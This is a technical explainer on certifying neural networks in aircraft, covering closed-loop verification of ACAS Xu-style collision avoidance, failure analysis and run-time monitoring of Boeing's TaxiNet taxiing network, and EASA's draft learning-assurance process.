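Even the ACAS Xu properties concern only one decision at a time. For example, Reluplex proved that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This property covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the intruder. They would close at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in less than a second. A strong turn in that time would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways. The proof is correct, but by then the drone's safety depends on the advice it received much earlier.

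To show that the drone avoids collisions, engineers must analyse the closed loop, in which each piece of advice changes the drone's course and therefore the network's next input. Sasaki et al. (2026) describe a separate competition for such problems.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, analysed the closed loop for two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, parts of which were not public. HorizontalCAS advises turns, as ACAS Xu does, and VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents. They divided all possible situations into small cells and used a verifier to find all the advice the networks could give in each cell. They then used the equations of motion to calculate which cells the aircraft could reach a second later. They started with every situation in which an encounter could begin and repeated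 the calculation until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. The system was safe if no reachable cell contained a near mid-air collision, which for HorizontalCAS means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally after losing vertical separation.

The method assumes that any advice possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it. A proof of safety is therefore reliable, but a near-collision that the method finds may be a false alarm.

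For VerticalCAS, the verifier answered 52.5 million queries in 5.5 hours of processor time. The system was safe if the intruder flew level and the pilot's acceleration stayed within 5 feet per second squared of the expected value. A pilot who took three seconds to respond could still get into a near-collision. If the intruder is slightly above and the system advises a descent while the pilot is still following earlier advice to climb, the aircraft may pass above the intruder, and the system may then reverse its advice. These reversals could continue until the two aircraft came too close. Julian and Kochenderfer left the networks unchanged and solved the problem by adding a rule that prevents more than one reversal.

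The proof for HorizontalCAS took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours. It guaranteed a distance of at least 1,046 feet, but only for one fixed speed per aircraft, an intruder that flew straight and a drone that turned at exactly the expected rate. The proof failed with slight deviations. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained new networks from a table with a lower penalty for alerts. These networks gave more alerts and were safe with turn-rate deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second. Safety could not be proved with errors of up to 5 per cent in the intruder's measured position.

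### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 prototype networks themselves, over their full range of speeds. They started with near-collisions and worked backwards. For each one, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier if the drone had been following a particular piece of advice. They then ran the networks at those positions to see whether they gave that advice. If so, Bak and Tran went back another second. If they reached a distance of more than 60,760 feet (about 10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, they had found a complete encounter that ended in a near-collision.

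To make the number of situations finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. Their first grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which divided the possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups. Whenever they found an unsafe encounter, they replayed it without rounding to check that it was still unsafe.

The assumptions favoured the drone. It had perfect sensors and followed advice instantly and exactly, and the intruder flew in a straight line at a constant speed. The search still found unsafe encounters, usually in less than a minute. In one, a slow drone began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but could not get out of the way in time. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this. In another, the drone was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it,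 and the networks caused a near-collision by turning it back into that path.

In a third encounter, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the intruder was directly behind the drone, and the network's input for the intruder's direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, the two ends of its range, although the real situation had barely changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

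They could prove safety only for a much narrower range. If the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the version with rounded inputs was safe, and the proof took 32 minutes. With the original networks, they found a near-collision at 964 feet per second.

Random simulation was much worse at finding these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches, each with 1.5 million encounters, the number developers had used to evaluate the prototype. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch averaged about 17 near-collisions, nearly all with a slow drone and a fast intruder. When the aircraft were approaching each other vertically, the average was only 0.07. At that rate, a tester who ran one batch would have about a 93 per cent chance of seeing no near-collisions.

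These results concern an early research prototype, and they do not establish whether the original table would have given the same bad advice. But they show that a network can satisfy sensible properties while the system containing it is unsafe. In the terms used earlier, each property was a contract for one decision, and nobody had shown that these contracts together prevent a collision.

### Falling back on the table

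Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, treated the table as the specification and tried to prove a different property, that a network gives the same advice as the table. The drone uses the table wherever they could not prove this.

They divided the range of inputs into boxes whose corners are entries in the table. A network passes in a box if every piece of advice it can give there matches the table's advice for at least one corner. If the table's advice is "strong left" at every corner, the network must give "strong left" throughout the box. If the advice is "strong left" at some corners and "weak left" at others, the network may give either. A fast, approximate verifier checked all the boxes first, and exact verifiers, including Reluplex, checked those it could not settle.

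In flight, a conventional program finds the box that contains the current situation. If the network failed in that box, the program takes the advice from a stored extract of the table. Otherwise, it uses the network. The extract needs about a tenth as much memory as the networks. Unlike with the simple monitors mentioned earlier, engineers know before take-off exactly where the program will switch from the network to the table.

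Damour and colleagues ran the check for aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. This gave 304,000 boxes, and the exact verifiers took between 48 and 63 hours, depending on network design. Covering all speeds would require 36.8 million boxes and take about eight months at the same rate, although today's verifiers are faster and the work is easy to divide among computers. Damour and colleagues argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case, but the unsafe encounters that Bak and Tran found often involved a much slower drone, so the other speeds probably need checking too.

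With this design, the network's safety depends largely on whether the table is safe. However, in about 13 per cent of the boxes, the advice differs between corners. In these boxes, the network may give different advice from the table, and a series of such differences could lead the drone along a different path. Damour and colleagues therefore also compare the two designs in simulated encounters.

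### When rounding spoils a proof

Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of each calculation. A 32-bit number, a common format for neural networks, holds about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1.

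Rounding can undermine a proof in two ways. The verifier may round a bound in the wrong direction and rule out a case that contains a counterexample. Or the proof may be correct for the mathematical network, but the computer on the aircraft may add the numbers in a different order and get a different score. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It regularly measured the accumulated error and restored its equations from the original ones when the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues said that this increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee them.

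The verification competition had to change its rules because of this problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another found a counterexample to it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample could overrule another tool's proof only if it broke the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran the network on a fixed set-up. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a very close case could still give a different result on another computer.

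Rounding matters most when two scores are nearly equal. In the three-unit example, the lowest possible score is 1 and the property forbids scores below 0.5, so a tiny error makes no difference. In the ACAS Xu table, Damour and colleagues found that the scores for different advice are very close when the aircraft are very near each other. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving that the right advice has the best score by more than the largest possible rounding error.

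Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. Engineers could then rely on a small checking program, and it would matter less who or what had written the verifier.

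### Why this network had a specification

The ACAS Xu networks were unusually easy to specify because the table already contained an answer for every situation on its grid. The table supplied the training data, the property to prove, the test oracle and the fallback. Developers normally worry that a network that memorises its training examples will do badly on new ones, but Damour and colleagues encouraged memorisation because the examples covered the whole range of inputs. The inputs were also easy to describe because a range of distances or speeds has a clear physical meaning, whereas nobody can describe all images of a runway by giving a range for each pixel.

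The table still needs validation. Its advice depends on the designers' model of how aircraft move and on the penalties they chose, and a network that copied the table perfectly would also copy any mistakes in that model or those penalties. But engineers could study the table, simulate it and agree on it as a standard before anyone trained a network. No such table exists for most tasks that developers give to neural networks, such as finding the centre line of a taxiway in a camera image.

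## A camera-guided taxiing aircraft: combining a network that cannot be specified with parts that can

Boeing built a research network called TaxiNet for this task. A camera on the aircraft's right wing photographs the ground ahead, and the network estimates two numbers from each picture. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centre line, in metres. The heading error is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the line, in degrees. A hand-written program, the controller, uses both numbers to steer the aircraft back towards the line. The aircraft moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats.

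Engineers can describe most of this loop precisely. They can read the controller's code, they have equations for how an aircraft responds to steering, and they can state what the whole system must do, such as stay within a certain distance of the line. The camera and the network are harder to describe. TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing never meant to put into service, but several research teams have used it to try out ways of drawing conclusions about a whole system from checks on its parts.

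### Why the network has no specification

TaxiNet's output is easy to specify. The position it reports should be within, say, half a metre of the true one, and testers can check this on any picture taken from a known position. A proof also needs a description of the inputs that the requirement covers. Ranges of values could describe the inputs for ACAS Xu, but they cannot do so for camera images. TaxiNet's input consists of 216,000 numbers, three colour values for each of 360 by 200 pixels, and these depend on the aircraft's position, the sun, the rain, the state of the paint and whatever else is in view.

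Researchers can get around this by replacing the real camera with a mathematical model, or with a second network that generates pictures, and proving properties of the combined system. The proof covers only the pictures that the replacement can produce. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) add in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that realistic cameras are hard to model and that such proofs generally work only for networks of modest size.

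In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 study for NASA, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues point out that verifying a system part by part relies on precise specifications, which neural networks rarely have. They add that the aircraft function containing a network should have requirements even when the network has none.

### Looking for failures in a flight simulator

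The most direct approach is to test the whole loop against the system-level requirement. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, using the flight simulator X-Plane to generate the camera images and calculate the aircraft's movements. Boeing did not at first tell the university researchers which images it had used for training, so they did not know where to expect gaps in the training data.

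Each run lasted 30 seconds. The researchers varied the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the type of cloud, the amount of rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle on a runway. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres to the side of the centre line and up to 30 degrees off course. Boeing required it to stay within 1.5 metres of the line. Since many runs started further away, the aircraft had ten seconds to get within that distance and then had to stay there.

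The aircraft met this requirement in only 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1 per cent. When the researchers gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, the aircraft met the requirement in every run that had failed, so the network was responsible for the failures.

Plotting the results against each condition revealed some of the causes. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also steered the aircraft off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crossed and interrupted the painted lines. It was harder to explain why, between 2 and 3 pm, the network did worse under a clear sky than under dark cloud, although it did very well at noon, when the light was brightest. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon.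 When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared.

They then retrained the network on the same number of pictures, drawn from a wider range of conditions:

| Training pictures | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random mix of all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread mix of all conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
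| Extra pictures of the crossing and the runway's first 400 metres | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. Adding pictures of the crossing improved performance at the crossing, although the aircraft still typically strayed by several metres, and performance on the rest of the runway became worse than with the two general mixes. When the researchers instead took the network from the second row and trained it further with added pictures of the crossing, its success rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent. Correcting one fault in a network can create others elsewhere, so engineers have to repeat the tests of the whole loop after each correction. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14 per cent failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system.

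### Splitting the search without specifying the network

Simulating the whole loop is slow, and many runs are wasted on situations where the network's output makes no difference. Sanjit Seshia, a co-author of the TaxiNet study, has proposed dividing the work between components without first writing a specification for each. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, by Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, applies this idea to a car that brakes automatically when a network detects an obstacle. One program searches for failures of the whole system, another analyses the network, and the two exchange results.

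The first program runs a simple model of the car twice, once with a network that is always right and once with a network that is always wrong. If the car stops in time in both cases, or hits the obstacle in both, the network's answer does not matter. The second program can then search only the remaining situations for pictures that the real network misclassifies. Finally, a full simulation checks whether those mistakes cause a collision. The requirement for the whole car thus determines which network errors to look for. The method can find failures efficiently, but finding none does not prove that none exist.

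### Working out what the network has to guarantee

A proof needs contracts. The basic rule for combining them has two conditions. Part A must keep a guarantee P whenever an assumption X holds, and the rest of the system, B, must ensure that X holds. The whole system then keeps the guarantee. In the usual notation,

⟨X, A, P⟩ and ⟨true, B, X⟩ together imply ⟨true, A ∥ B, P⟩,

where "true" stands for no assumption and A ∥ B means A and B running together. The rule avoids the circular reasoning described in the first section because B has to ensure X without relying on a guarantee from A.

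For the taxiing aircraft, A is the controller and the aircraft, and B is the camera and the network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates X from A and P without looking at the network, whereas engineers would normally write X first and then check both conditions. The paper uses two limits from Boeing: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and must never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

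In the simplest model, the aircraft is left of the line, on it or right of it, and points left, straight or right, so the network can give nine different reports. The controller responds with one of three commands (turn left, go straight or turn right), and each command follows from three of the reports. A program works backwards from the states in which the aircraft has broken a limit and rules out every report that would lead there. The result is the weakest assumption, which allows every safe sequence of reports and forbids all others.

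| True state of the aircraft | Safe commands | Acceptable reports, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| On the line, pointing straight | Any | 9 |
| Right of the line, pointing straight | Straight or left | 6 |
| Right of the line, pointing right | Left | 3 |

In the last row, three reports are safe: the correct one, "right of the line, pointing right", and two incorrect ones, "on the line, pointing right" and "right of the line, pointing straight". The controller turns left in all three cases. Any other report would make it steer the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far. In the first row, even a completely wrong report is harmless at that moment, because a single bad command can't break either limit.

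This gives developers something close to the missing specification. It identifies which mistakes matter in each position, though not which report each picture should produce, and testers can check labelled pictures against it. Boeing was using these results to help write requirements for the network. The first condition of the contract rule holds by construction. The second, that the network always satisfies X, remains unproved, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a proof infeasible. Engineers can either measure how often the network breaks the assumption or check its reports while the aircraft is moving.

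### Replacing the network with its error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, take the first option. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures from Boeing and counted how often it gave each answer for each true state. These were the results for heading:

| True heading | Pictures | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
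|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers position. The two tables replace the camera and the network in a model of the loop. At each step, the model draws a report at random according to the measured probabilities, applies the controller's rule and moves the aircraft. A program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the exact chance of breaking a limit within a given number of steps. The network's size does not matter, because the model contains only its error rates. The calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

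We can work out two steps by hand. Suppose the aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight. The measured rates give a 27 per cent chance that the controller turns right, mostly because the network often mistakes a straight heading for a left one. If it does, the aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right, and the chance that the next report causes another right turn is 3.7 per cent. The chance that the aircraft turns too far to the right within two steps is the product of the two, about 1 per cent. The chance of turning too far to the left is negligible.

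The multiplication assumes that the second error is independent of the first, apart from the effect of the aircraft's new position. A shadow that causes an error in one picture will probably still be there in the next. In the extreme case, where the network repeats its first report, the aircraft turns the same way twice whenever the first report causes a turn. The chance of breaking the heading limit is then 39 per cent instead of 1 per cent, although the table of error rates is the same.

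Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the pictures are independent samples of what the camera will see in service, and that those conditions do not change over time. They also calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of pictures, but this was much slower, and they could not get beyond four steps within two hours. The intervals leave out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, the network did not report "right" for any of the 2,101 pictures with a left heading. By the formula used for flight-control software, this shows with 99 per cent confidence only that the error occurs in fewer than about 0.2 per cent of such pictures.

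### One average for day and dusk

The assumption that the pictures are representative matters a great deal. Watson and colleagues divided Boeing's pictures into bright and dark ones and found that TaxiNet reported the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright pictures but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. They built a separate table of error rates for each group and calculated the chance that the aircraft would break a limit during two periods of 20 steps. The aircraft started on the line and pointing straight at least 90 per cent of the time.

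| Light in the two periods | Highest chance of breaking a limit |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One average table for all pictures | 30.7% |

The average is about ten times too high for an aircraft in bright light and only a little over half the correct figure for one in the dark. An engineer who saw only the average might reject a system that could be developed for daytime use, or underestimate the danger at dusk.

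Splitting the operating conditions also makes it possible to reuse results. The researchers summarise each period once and then combine the summaries in any order. If they can find a set of starting conditions for which the chance of failure in a period is at most ε, and after which the surviving aircraft is still within the same set, the chance of failure over k periods is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

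For bright light alone, they could show this with ε = 0.01, which gives a limit of 9.6 per cent over ten periods. For any mixture of bright and dark, they used ε = 0.306, which gives a limit of 97 per cent over ten periods, a correct result but useless as evidence of safety. Watson and colleagues warn that their models are simplified and that readers should put little trust in the absolute numbers.

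Bright and dark may not be the right division either. In Fremont's simulations, the shadow caused trouble on clear afternoons, which would count as bright. A single table for bright light would average over pictures with and without the shadow, repeating the original mistake on a smaller scale. Engineers can add a category for shadows once they know shadows cause trouble, but the method gives them no way to find the categories they have missed.

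### Watching the network while it works

The second option is to check the network during operation. The basic design is called Simplex. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, credits Seto and colleagues with proposing the name in 1998 and Lui Sha with applying the idea to aircraft in 2001, under the motto "simplicity to control complexity". A complicated component normally controls the system. A simple monitor checks it, and if the system approaches a limit, a switch transfers control to a simple fallback. Engineers then have to establish only that the monitor, switch and fallback work, which they can do with conventional methods.

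The standards body ASTM turned this design into a standard for drones, F3269, in 2017. The later edition (ASTM, 2021) presents the approach, called run-time assurance, as an alternative or a supplement to assurance at the design stage. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain two of its main ideas. First, the monitor, switch and fallback need the level of assurance that the complicated component would otherwise have needed, which is level A if that component's failure could be catastrophic. Second, engineers have to check that every condition in which the component will operate has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, they must develop it or prohibit operation in those conditions.

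The weakest assumption from the contract analysis can serve as a monitor. It tracks the commands rather than comparing the network's reports with the aircraft's true position, which the system relies on the network to find. If an aircraft starts on the line and the first report makes it turn right, it must now be right of the line and pointing right, so the monitor accepts the next report only if it makes the aircraft turn left. In the simplest model, this monitor needs 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft. The model checker confirmed that the aircraft never broke a limit with the monitor in place.

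The monitor has two drawbacks. It relies on the aircraft moving exactly as the model predicts, but a real aircraft may skid or drift in the wind, and small deviations add up. It also aborts the run whenever the network breaks the assumption made about it, and the chance of an abort approaches 100 per cent as the run gets longer. A more accurate network only delays the abort.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a monitored version of TaxiNet that uses other sensors. One monitor estimates the distance from the centre line using GPS velocity, another finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and a third uses acceleration measurements. The system selects the estimate with the least uncertainty, predicts where the aircraft would stop, and slows or stops it if necessary. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the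 network time to recover, which helps avoid needless stops on a runway. Another monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data, and the system uses the result to decide when to resume normal taxiing.

To provoke failures, the developers trained one network only on morning pictures and ran it at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon pictures and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. These two demonstrations show that the design can work, but they cannot establish how often the monitors would miss a dangerous error.

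### What a monitor is worth

If every dangerous error that the monitor catches ends safely, the frequency of accidents is

h = r × m,

where r is the rate of dangerous errors by the network and m is the share of them that the monitor misses. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error on one taxi trip in 1,000 and the monitor misses one error in 1,000. An accident then occurs on one trip in a million. Neither part is especially reliable by aviation standards, yet the combination is a thousand times better than the network alone.

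The calculation is valid only if m is the share missed among the errors that the network actually makes. Suppose testers measured it by feeding false positions into the system in ordinary daylight. In service, however, a tenth of the network's dangerous errors occur when low sun reflects off wet tarmac, and the glare also hides half of those errors from a monitor that uses the same camera. The true share is

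m = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509,

and an accident occurs on about one trip in 20,000, or 51 times as often as expected. Making the monitor perfect in ordinary daylight would hardly help, because nearly all the missed errors occur in glare. This is the same problem that prevents engineers from simply multiplying the failure probabilities of two reactor protection systems, and the exception for a channel that may be perfect would apply only to a very simple monitor.

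Using different sensors should reduce the overlap, since glare does not affect GPS. But in Cofer's design, the image-processing monitor also corrects the GPS position from time to time, and the acceleration monitor takes its starting position from one of the other two. If glare caused an image-processing error just before a correction, the error could spread to all three monitors.

Real monitors can also miss a much larger share of errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested a check that looks for patterns inside TaxiNet associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. It accepted 82 per cent of the pictures, and the network got the heading right in 76 per cent of those, compared with 70 per cent of all pictures. But by their figures, the check also accepted 2,190 of the 3,333 pictures where the network got the heading wrong. Not all of these errors would be dangerous, but a check that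 misses two-thirds of them can only be a small part of a safety argument.

### When there is no safe fallback

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, accept that run-time assurance has worked well in aviation but doubt that it transfers easily to machine learning. One reason, mentioned in the first section, is that a program for detecting unfamiliar conditions is often learned itself. Another is that an input may look familiar and still cause an error, and nobody can specify a monitor for such surprises. Even if the monitor and fallback meet level A, current practice requires the complicated component to reach level C and the monitor to detect all of that component's failures in all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues think it unclear whether a learned component can meet either requirement.

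If a conventional fallback program can do the whole job safely, it is fair to ask why the aircraft needs a network. ACAS Xu used networks to save memory. A fallback that can do only part of the job must still be able to keep everyone safe when it takes over in any situation where the network might fail.

Taxiing is a favourable case because a slow-moving aircraft can usually stop. But stopping on an active runway creates a new danger unless air traffic control can keep other aircraft away. The crew can also act as a fallback. In an experimental auto-taxi system described by Inside Unmanned Systems, they can override the automation at any time, though this only helps if they notice the problem soon enough.

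Beyond a certain speed during take-off, too little runway remains for the aircraft to brake, and the safest course is normally to continue into the air. A monitor that detected a network's steering error at that point could not respond by stopping the aircraft. It would need a second way of keeping the aircraft straight until lift-off that worked in the same light and weather in which the network had just failed. If engineers cannot provide one, under the rule in F3269 they must not let the network steer during that part of the take-off.

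## Draft European rules for machine learning in aircraft: how a learned part is to be approved

A runtime monitor lets engineers rely less on a network, but only where a safe fallback exists. Otherwise, someone has to approve the network itself. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that aviation has no process for certifying one yet. EASA is drafting a process that relies on separate validation. Engineers isolate the learned part, give it its own requirements and operating conditions, check it with new methods, and then validate the system around it mostly with existing ones.

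### Why the existing method does not fit

DO-178C, the guidance for conventional aircraft software, requires developers to trace code to requirements and to measure how much of the code their tests execute. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the industry's draft standard for machine learning, lists three assumptions behind this approach that do not hold for neural networks: engineers start from written knowledge, people design the software so that others can read and audit it, and the source code traces to functional requirements.

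If a network must find runways, developers can trace that requirement only to the network as a whole. A single image may execute almost all of the network's code. Replacing the weights with random numbers would hardly change the code coverage, but the network would no longer find runways.

The training data act as part of the specification, so a wrong label is in effect a wrong requirement. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, warn that a network may learn its annotators' systematic errors, and that tests using the same labels may not reveal them. If the annotators always marked the start of the runway 50 metres too far along, the network would learn to do the same and would pass its tests, just as the software at Warsaw met a specification that was wrong.

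Much of the old method still applies. Balduzzi and colleagues went through the ten groups of objectives in DO-178C and found that four, including quality assurance and version control, need no additions for a neural network. The other six need extra evidence, mostly about data. For example, reviewers have to check whether the tests cover the code and also whether the test images cover the operating conditions.

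### From a V to a W

Aircraft developers usually follow a V-shaped process. On the way down, they divide the aircraft's requirements among its systems and then among pieces of software and hardware. On the way up, they test the pieces, then the systems, and finally the aircraft.

EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean adapted this process for machine learning in a joint project that ended in 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a second project, which worked out the remaining steps. The new process is W-shaped because developers build and check the learned part twice. They first train a model on powerful computers and verify it there, at the middle peak of the W. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion may change its answers.

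Balduzzi and colleagues applied this process to Daedalean's landing system in a study for the FAA. Daedalean helped devise the process and built the system, so the study is a worked example by an interested party.

### Isolating the learned part

The system gives the pilot of a small aircraft landing guidance from camera images. One network, the runway detector, finds a runway in a 12-megapixel image and cuts out that part. A second network, the runway extractor, measures six features of the runway's outline, such as the position of its near end. A conventional program combines these measurements with the runway's known width to calculate where the aircraft is, and another program smooths the results over time.

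Daedalean split the task instead of using a single network to compute the aircraft's position directly from the image. This made the learned part easier to check, because a person can see whether the outline fits the runway in the picture.

Engineers then work out how much harm a failure of each function could cause. If the system only advises a pilot who can see the runway in daylight, wrong guidance without a warning is a major failure, and the guidance function needs level C. If the system lands the aircraft by itself, the same error could make it hit the ground, so the function needs level A.

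Some of the extractor's requirements concern ordinary software, such as running the network in less than 5 milliseconds, and developers check these under DO-178C. Others concern data, such as the requirement that the network identify runways between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles away in images within set limits of brightness, contrast and sharpness. Balduzzi and colleagues advise against treating the data requirements as a separate item, because nobody could verify such an item by itself. The smallest part that engineers can validate separately is therefore the network together with the program that runs it. The industry's draft standard similarly groups one or more models and the data processing they need into a "machine learning constituent".

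EASA asks for two descriptions of the operating conditions, one for the system and a more detailed one for the learned part. The system's description might specify daylight and good visibility, while the learned part's specifies an image brightness between 30 and 140. Engineers have to show that the two descriptions are consistent. For example, low sun over fresh snow meets the system's description but might produce images brighter than 140.

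### Checking the data and the training

The data must be complete, with enough examples of all the relevant conditions, and representative, with those conditions occurring about as often as they will in service. Daedalean used over 200,000 real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, plus 30,000 synthetic ones. Trained annotators spent about 20 seconds on each real image. Developers inspected a random sample from each batch and could accept or reject the whole batch, but not correct individual labels.

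Before training begins, developers decide how to measure errors and set a target, so that they cannot lower it later. They then train successive versions and compare them on a validation set. In a simplified account of the detector's training, the first version memorised its examples, and the fourth met the target.

Choosing the version that scores best on the validation set gradually turns that set into training data, since the chosen version may simply suit those particular images. The W-shaped process therefore requires a separate test set that the developers never use during training. Ideally, another team assembles this set from the written requirements, which also shows whether the requirements are clear enough.

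Daedalean did not produce a test set for this study because of the cost and because the system was still in design. Balduzzi and colleagues used the validation images instead, so the study did not try out one of the most important safeguards in the process. The validation results are still informative. At one stage of training, the extractor located the near end of the runway with these errors:

| Validation images | Median error, pixels | Error exceeded in 5% of images, pixels | Errors within the network's stated uncertainty |
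|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from approaches used in training | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| New approaches at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| New approaches in Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| New approaches at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from the training data | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

Results on the random images look better than they should because some of the images are almost identical to training images taken a fraction of a second earlier. On unfamiliar runways, the median error was about eleven times larger. The network also estimates the uncertainty of each measurement. If these estimates were accurate, about 68 per cent of the errors would fall within the estimated range, but on unfamiliar runways only 27 per cent did. The network therefore greatly underestimated its uncertainty where it was least accurate, which is a problem for any program that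 relies on these estimates. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised aspects of the runways in its training data and needed more development.

### Putting the part back into the system

After converting the model, developers repeat the tests on the aircraft's computer and check the model's speed and memory use. An independent reviewer then confirms that no test data leaked into training and that the data meet the requirements. Finally, engineers test the system against its original requirements.

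In March 2021, Daedalean flew 18 approaches in Florida with FAA researchers present. The guidance system was a development version with an ordinary graphics processor, which would have been hard to certify. Guidance failed temporarily on two approaches. Balduzzi and colleagues judged that the system had performed well and that they understood the failures. But the company had already collected images on 29 approaches to runways used in the demonstration, so the flights provide little evidence of how the system performs on unfamiliar runways.

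Engineers also have to calculate how the network's errors affect the rest of the system. The tracker, a conventional program, continues to follow a runway through short gaps and gives up only after a set number of consecutive frames without a detection. Balduzzi and colleagues consider a network that misses the runway in 10 per cent of frames. Over five minutes at six frames a second, there are 1,800 frames. If the tracker gives up after k consecutive misses, the chance that it loses the runway is roughly

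1,800 × 0.9 × 0.1ᵏ.

This gives 1.6 per cent for k = 5 and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ for k = 10. A mediocre network combined with a simple program appears very reliable.

The calculation assumes that a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next frame more likely. Balduzzi and colleagues did not measure this for the detector, but they found that the extractor's errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 19 frames. If glare made the detector miss the runway for that long, the tracker would lose the runway with either setting. The chance of losing it would then depend mainly on how often such glare occurs. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a complete assessment would have to include these correlations.

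### Does the process produce a failure probability?

Showing that developers labelled images carefully and kept the test set secret does not establish a failure rate, and neither does meeting the objectives of DO-178C. EASA and Daedalean reply that the W-shaped process is meant to end in a numerical guarantee of performance on new data.

The guarantee comes from a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data its developers have. It has the form

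P(|E_new − E_known| < ε) > 1 − δ,

where E_known is the average error on the known data, E_new is the average error on all data of the same kind, ε is the largest gap allowed, and δ is the chance of having drawn a misleading sample.

Some bounds on the error rate depend on the complexity of the model and the amount of training data. For a large network, these are usually too loose to be useful. For instance, a bound that puts the error rate below 150 per cent is true of every network. Balduzzi and colleagues accept this criticism and cite more recent research in which the bound guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5 per cent for an image classifier that scored 65 per cent on validation data.

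They therefore prefer bounds that depend only on test results. If errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ, the gap after n independent test images is at most

ε = zσ/√n,

where z depends on δ. Balduzzi and colleagues measure each error as a multiple of the network's stated uncertainty and assume that σ is no more than 5. With a million images and a δ below one in 100 million, z is about 5.8, so ε is only 0.029. Collecting the images would take 46 hours of flying, and 20 annotators could label them in about six weeks.

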